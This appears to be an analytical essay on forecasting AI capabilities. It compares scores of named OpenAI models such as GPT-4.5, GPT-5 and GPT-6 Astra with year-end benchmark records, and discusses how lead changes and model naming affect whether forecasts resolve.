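GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test in the table, including by 18 points on GPQA. Someone who forecast only the GPT line might have been quite accurate. GPT-4.5 also beat o3-mini on MMMLU and solved three times as many SWE-Lancer jobs, so a forecaster who picked those tests might have thought the GPT line was still ahead.

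GPT-4.5's ranking in safety testing matched its ranking on GPQA. OpenAI (2025) wrote in the system card that GPT-4.5 "is not a frontier model" and that it did worse than o1, o3-mini and OpenAI's deep research agent on most tests of dangerous capabilities. METR estimated that an early version had a time horizon of around 30 minutes, and found that it performed between GPT-4o and o1.

Leaving out o3, which OpenAI hadn't yet released, would narrow the GPQA gap but not close it, because o1 came out in 2024 and scored about 78%. o1 also scored five points higher than GPT-4.5 on Epoch AI's index.

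### What Lifland's rules would have done

The six-month rule would have allowed post-training enhancements until 27 August 2025, and these could have raised GPT-4.5's GPQA score somewhat. Taking the most common of 64 answers had added nine points to o1's AIME score. The same gain would have taken GPT-4.5 to about 80% on GPQA, well below the record of 87.7%. The gain from this technique varies by model and test, but GPT-4.5 would have needed 16 points to match the record.

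Outside engineering could have mattered more on SWE-bench Verified, where it had nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score. GPT-4.5 had less room for such a gain because its 38.0% was already OpenAI's best internal result. Engineers also had little reason to try, since GPT-4.5 cost more to use than GPT-4o and OpenAI warned on launch day that it might not keep the model available to developers long term.

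Most of the template's questions might not have resolved at all:

- GPQA could resolve straight away from OpenAI's launch table.
- SWE-bench needed a judgement, because the template didn't specify Verified, the only version for which OpenAI gave a score.
- WebArena, GAIA and InterCode depended on somebody else testing GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's launch table didn't include them.
- Anthropic's replication tasks probably depended on Anthropic choosing to test a competitor's model.
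- Chatbot Arena could resolve once users had voted on enough of GPT-4.5's answers.

GPT-4.5 probably had its best chance of looking like a leading model on the Arena question. OpenAI's testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's on 57% to 63% of queries, depending on the query type. That is a lead of roughly 48 to 94 points on Arena's scale. OpenAI chose both the testers and the queries, so Arena's users might have voted differently.

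This leaves GPQA as the only benchmark with a clean result for both of Lifland's questions. If he gave the same GPQA forecast for both, one or both must have been off by at least eight points.

The remark was about his predictions, which could reasonably have been similar even though the results ended up 16 points apart. In early 2024 it was reasonable to expect that GPT-4.5 would come out around the end of the year and be the best model. It came out only eight weeks late, but OpenAI's own o1 and o3 models beat it. The conversion formula counts o1 and o3 as rivals even though OpenAI built them, so a forecaster who considered only other companies' models would have left out the strongest competitor.

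The name also carries a lot of weight here. If OpenAI had called o3 "GPT-4.5", the GPQA results would have matched to the decimal.

### GPT-5 against two years of records

Lifland did not say whether his forecasts for GPT-5 and for the end of 2024 would be similar, and he presumably expected GPT-5 to do better. GPT-5's scores were much closer to the 2024 records than GPT-4.5's were. According to OpenAI's launch post, GPT-5 scored 85.7% on GPQA without tools, and the Pro version scored 88.4%. The record eight months earlier was 87.7%. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 scored about three points above o3's announced score and 13 points above the best eligible system.

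The GPQA match is little evidence for or against Lifland's reasoning. It happened because o3's score was such a large jump that OpenAI's next numbered model only just matched it, and because scores near the ceiling are close together anyway.

By the end of 2025, GPT-5's launch scores were behind the records again. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) lists the developers' own results as of 11 December. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think led GPQA with 93.8%, and Claude Opus 4.5 led SWE-bench Verified with 80.9%. GPT-5's scores were five to six points lower on both.

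On Epoch AI's capabilities index, GPT-5 scores 150.0 and GPT-5.2 Pro, the year-end leader, scores 154.7. A pace of 14 points a year would add 5.6 points in the 146 days between GPT-5's release and the end of December. The actual gap of 4.7 points is close to what a forecaster would expect from the dates alone.

Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on METR's old tasks and 1.5 times on the new ones.

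All these gaps change if GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 count as versions of GPT-5. Lifland's rule, applied to GPT-5, would take the best GPT-5-based system by 7 February 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 93.2% on GPQA and GPT-5.2 scored 80.0% on SWE-bench Verified, each within a point of the 2025 record. On the index the gap would vanish, because GPT-5.2 Pro set the record. On Humanity's Last Exam the gap would still be 4.4 points, with GPT-5.2 Pro at 36.6% and Gemini 3 Deep Think at 41.0%. Epoch AI's table also dates GPT-5.3 Codex to 5 February, two days before the deadline, so the forecaster would have had to decide whether that model counts too.

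I'd expect most question writers to reject GPT-5.2 if they wanted the launch model, and the evidence leans that way too.

 

Buntz cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI developed GPT-5.2 under its own codename, "Garlic", and rushed its release after chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red" over the competition. That sounds more like a new model than an enhancement of an old one. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports that the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 76.3% to 80% in the four weeks after GPT-5.1, a gain that could fit either description.

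The "code red" also casts doubt on the conversion formula's assumption that a model's release date is independent of its rivals' scores. If a laboratory speeds up a release because a competitor has taken the lead, the competitor's high score makes the laboratory's next model more likely to come out by the deadline.

### GPT-6 Astra and the records of autumn 2026

GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's index when the model came out in September 2026, and Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reported that it topped most leaderboards. It also led on ARC-AGI-3 with either harness.

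Astra trailed on Humanity's Last Exam at launch. It scored 57.2% with tools in OpenAI's launch figures, against 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released two days earlier. GPT-5, by contrast, took a few months to fall behind on the index. A forecaster who predicted Astra's release date correctly but assumed that the newest flagship would set every record would have overestimated its score by almost eight points.

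On Agents' Last Exam, which tests multi-step professional work, Engadget reported 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a new high on the exam, 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra. If both figures use the same scoring, the new record is about 64.5%. The announcement also claims a nine-point gain on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific work on the command line, and both gains came within eleven weeks.

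OpenAI also put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam. IBTimes UK explains that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which a fallback model was used. Fable scored about 59% on the 113 tasks, so its score on the full set would be between 54.6% and 62.0%, depending on the other nine. Astra would still lead by between 2.5 and 10 points.

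As with GPT-5.2, the gap depends on whether GPT-6.2 Astra counts as a version of GPT-6. If it does, OpenAI's named model holds the Agents' Last Exam record and the gap is zero. A question about "the next Astra" after GPT-6 would also resolve on GPT-6.2 Astra, but a question about GPT-6.1 Astra by name would remain unresolved because OpenAI shelved that model.

The November figures are the latest records, and a rival could still beat them before the end of December.

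### How long a model stays in front

Epoch AI's count of lead changes helps explain why 2023 looks so different from later years. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch AI researcher Jaeho Lee's finding that Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 on the capabilities index in February 2024, and that the lead then changed hands 17 times through June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead after GPT-4's, at just over three months.

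GPT-5 would have needed to lead for 21 weeks to hold the record at the end of 2025, and GPT-6 Astra would need to lead for 17 weeks to hold it at the end of 2026. None of the leaders between GPT-4 and mid-2026 led for that long. If the pace hasn't changed, a model that takes the lead in mid-November has about an even chance of keeping it until the new year. So even when a forecaster is sure that the next model will set a record, a forecast of that model's score is a good forecast of the year-end record only if the model is released late in the year.

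A model sometimes loses the lead to another model from the same company. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini, and its o3-pro followed o3. A forecast for "OpenAI's best model on 31 December" could therefore stay accurate through several changes that would make a forecast for one named model wrong.

The count also includes tiny leads that may not be real. In June 2026, ProPakistani (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160. Epoch AI's later table has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, at 161.3 to 161.0, with uncertainty intervals more than ten points wide for both. By September, Fable 5 held the record again, at 162.5. New benchmarks may have caused some of these changes. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that seven of the tests Epoch AI had just started tracking also fed into the index.

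The end of 2025 has a similar problem. An earlier Epoch AI table put Gemini 3 Pro first at 154.0 and GPT-5.2 at 152.0, but the later one puts GPT-5.2 Pro first at 154.7. The record moved by less than a point, but its holder changed from Google to OpenAI. The revision would barely affect the accuracy of a forecast of the best score, but it would turn a losing bet on GPT-5.2 Pro as the leading model into a winning one.

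### Pairs chosen with hindsight

All four named models are OpenAI's, and choosing a different company would give different results. Anthropic's next Opus model in autumn 2025 was Claude Opus 4.5, which held the SWE-bench Verified record at the end of the year, so its score and the year-end record were the same. The same was true of Gemini 3 on GPQA. Nobody picked these pairs in advance, and with several companies and dozens of benchmarks, it's easy to find a match or a large gap for almost any year.

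The GPT-4.5 pair is better evidence than the others because Lifland named both the model and the date before either result existed, but only one benchmark allows a clean comparison.

The eleven rows also represent far fewer than eleven independent cases, because o3's announcement affects four of them and GPT-5 appears in five. Counting each year as one case leaves four. If the successor matched the record only in 2023, the 95% confidence interval for how often that happens is about 1% to 81%.

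We also can't compare the gaps in points from one year to the next. Epoch AI compared GPT-4 and GPT-5 using benchmarks that were prominent in each model's time, since there is no single objective measure of long-term progress. GPT-5 Pro's gap of 5.4 points on GPQA is smaller than Astra's 7.8 on Humanity's Last Exam, but it is larger when measured by the odds of a correct answer. The record holder's odds were twice GPT-5 Pro's on GPQA and 1.4 times Astra's on Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-4.5's gap on GPQA was the largest of the three on both measures, with the record holder's odds 2.9 times as high.

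These pairs show that a 16-point gap can occur even when the successor arrives only eight weeks after the deadline, but they don't show how often to expect one. Estimating that would require the same people to forecast both quantities, for many models and dates, before either was known. Lifland's spreadsheet is the closest attempt in this record.
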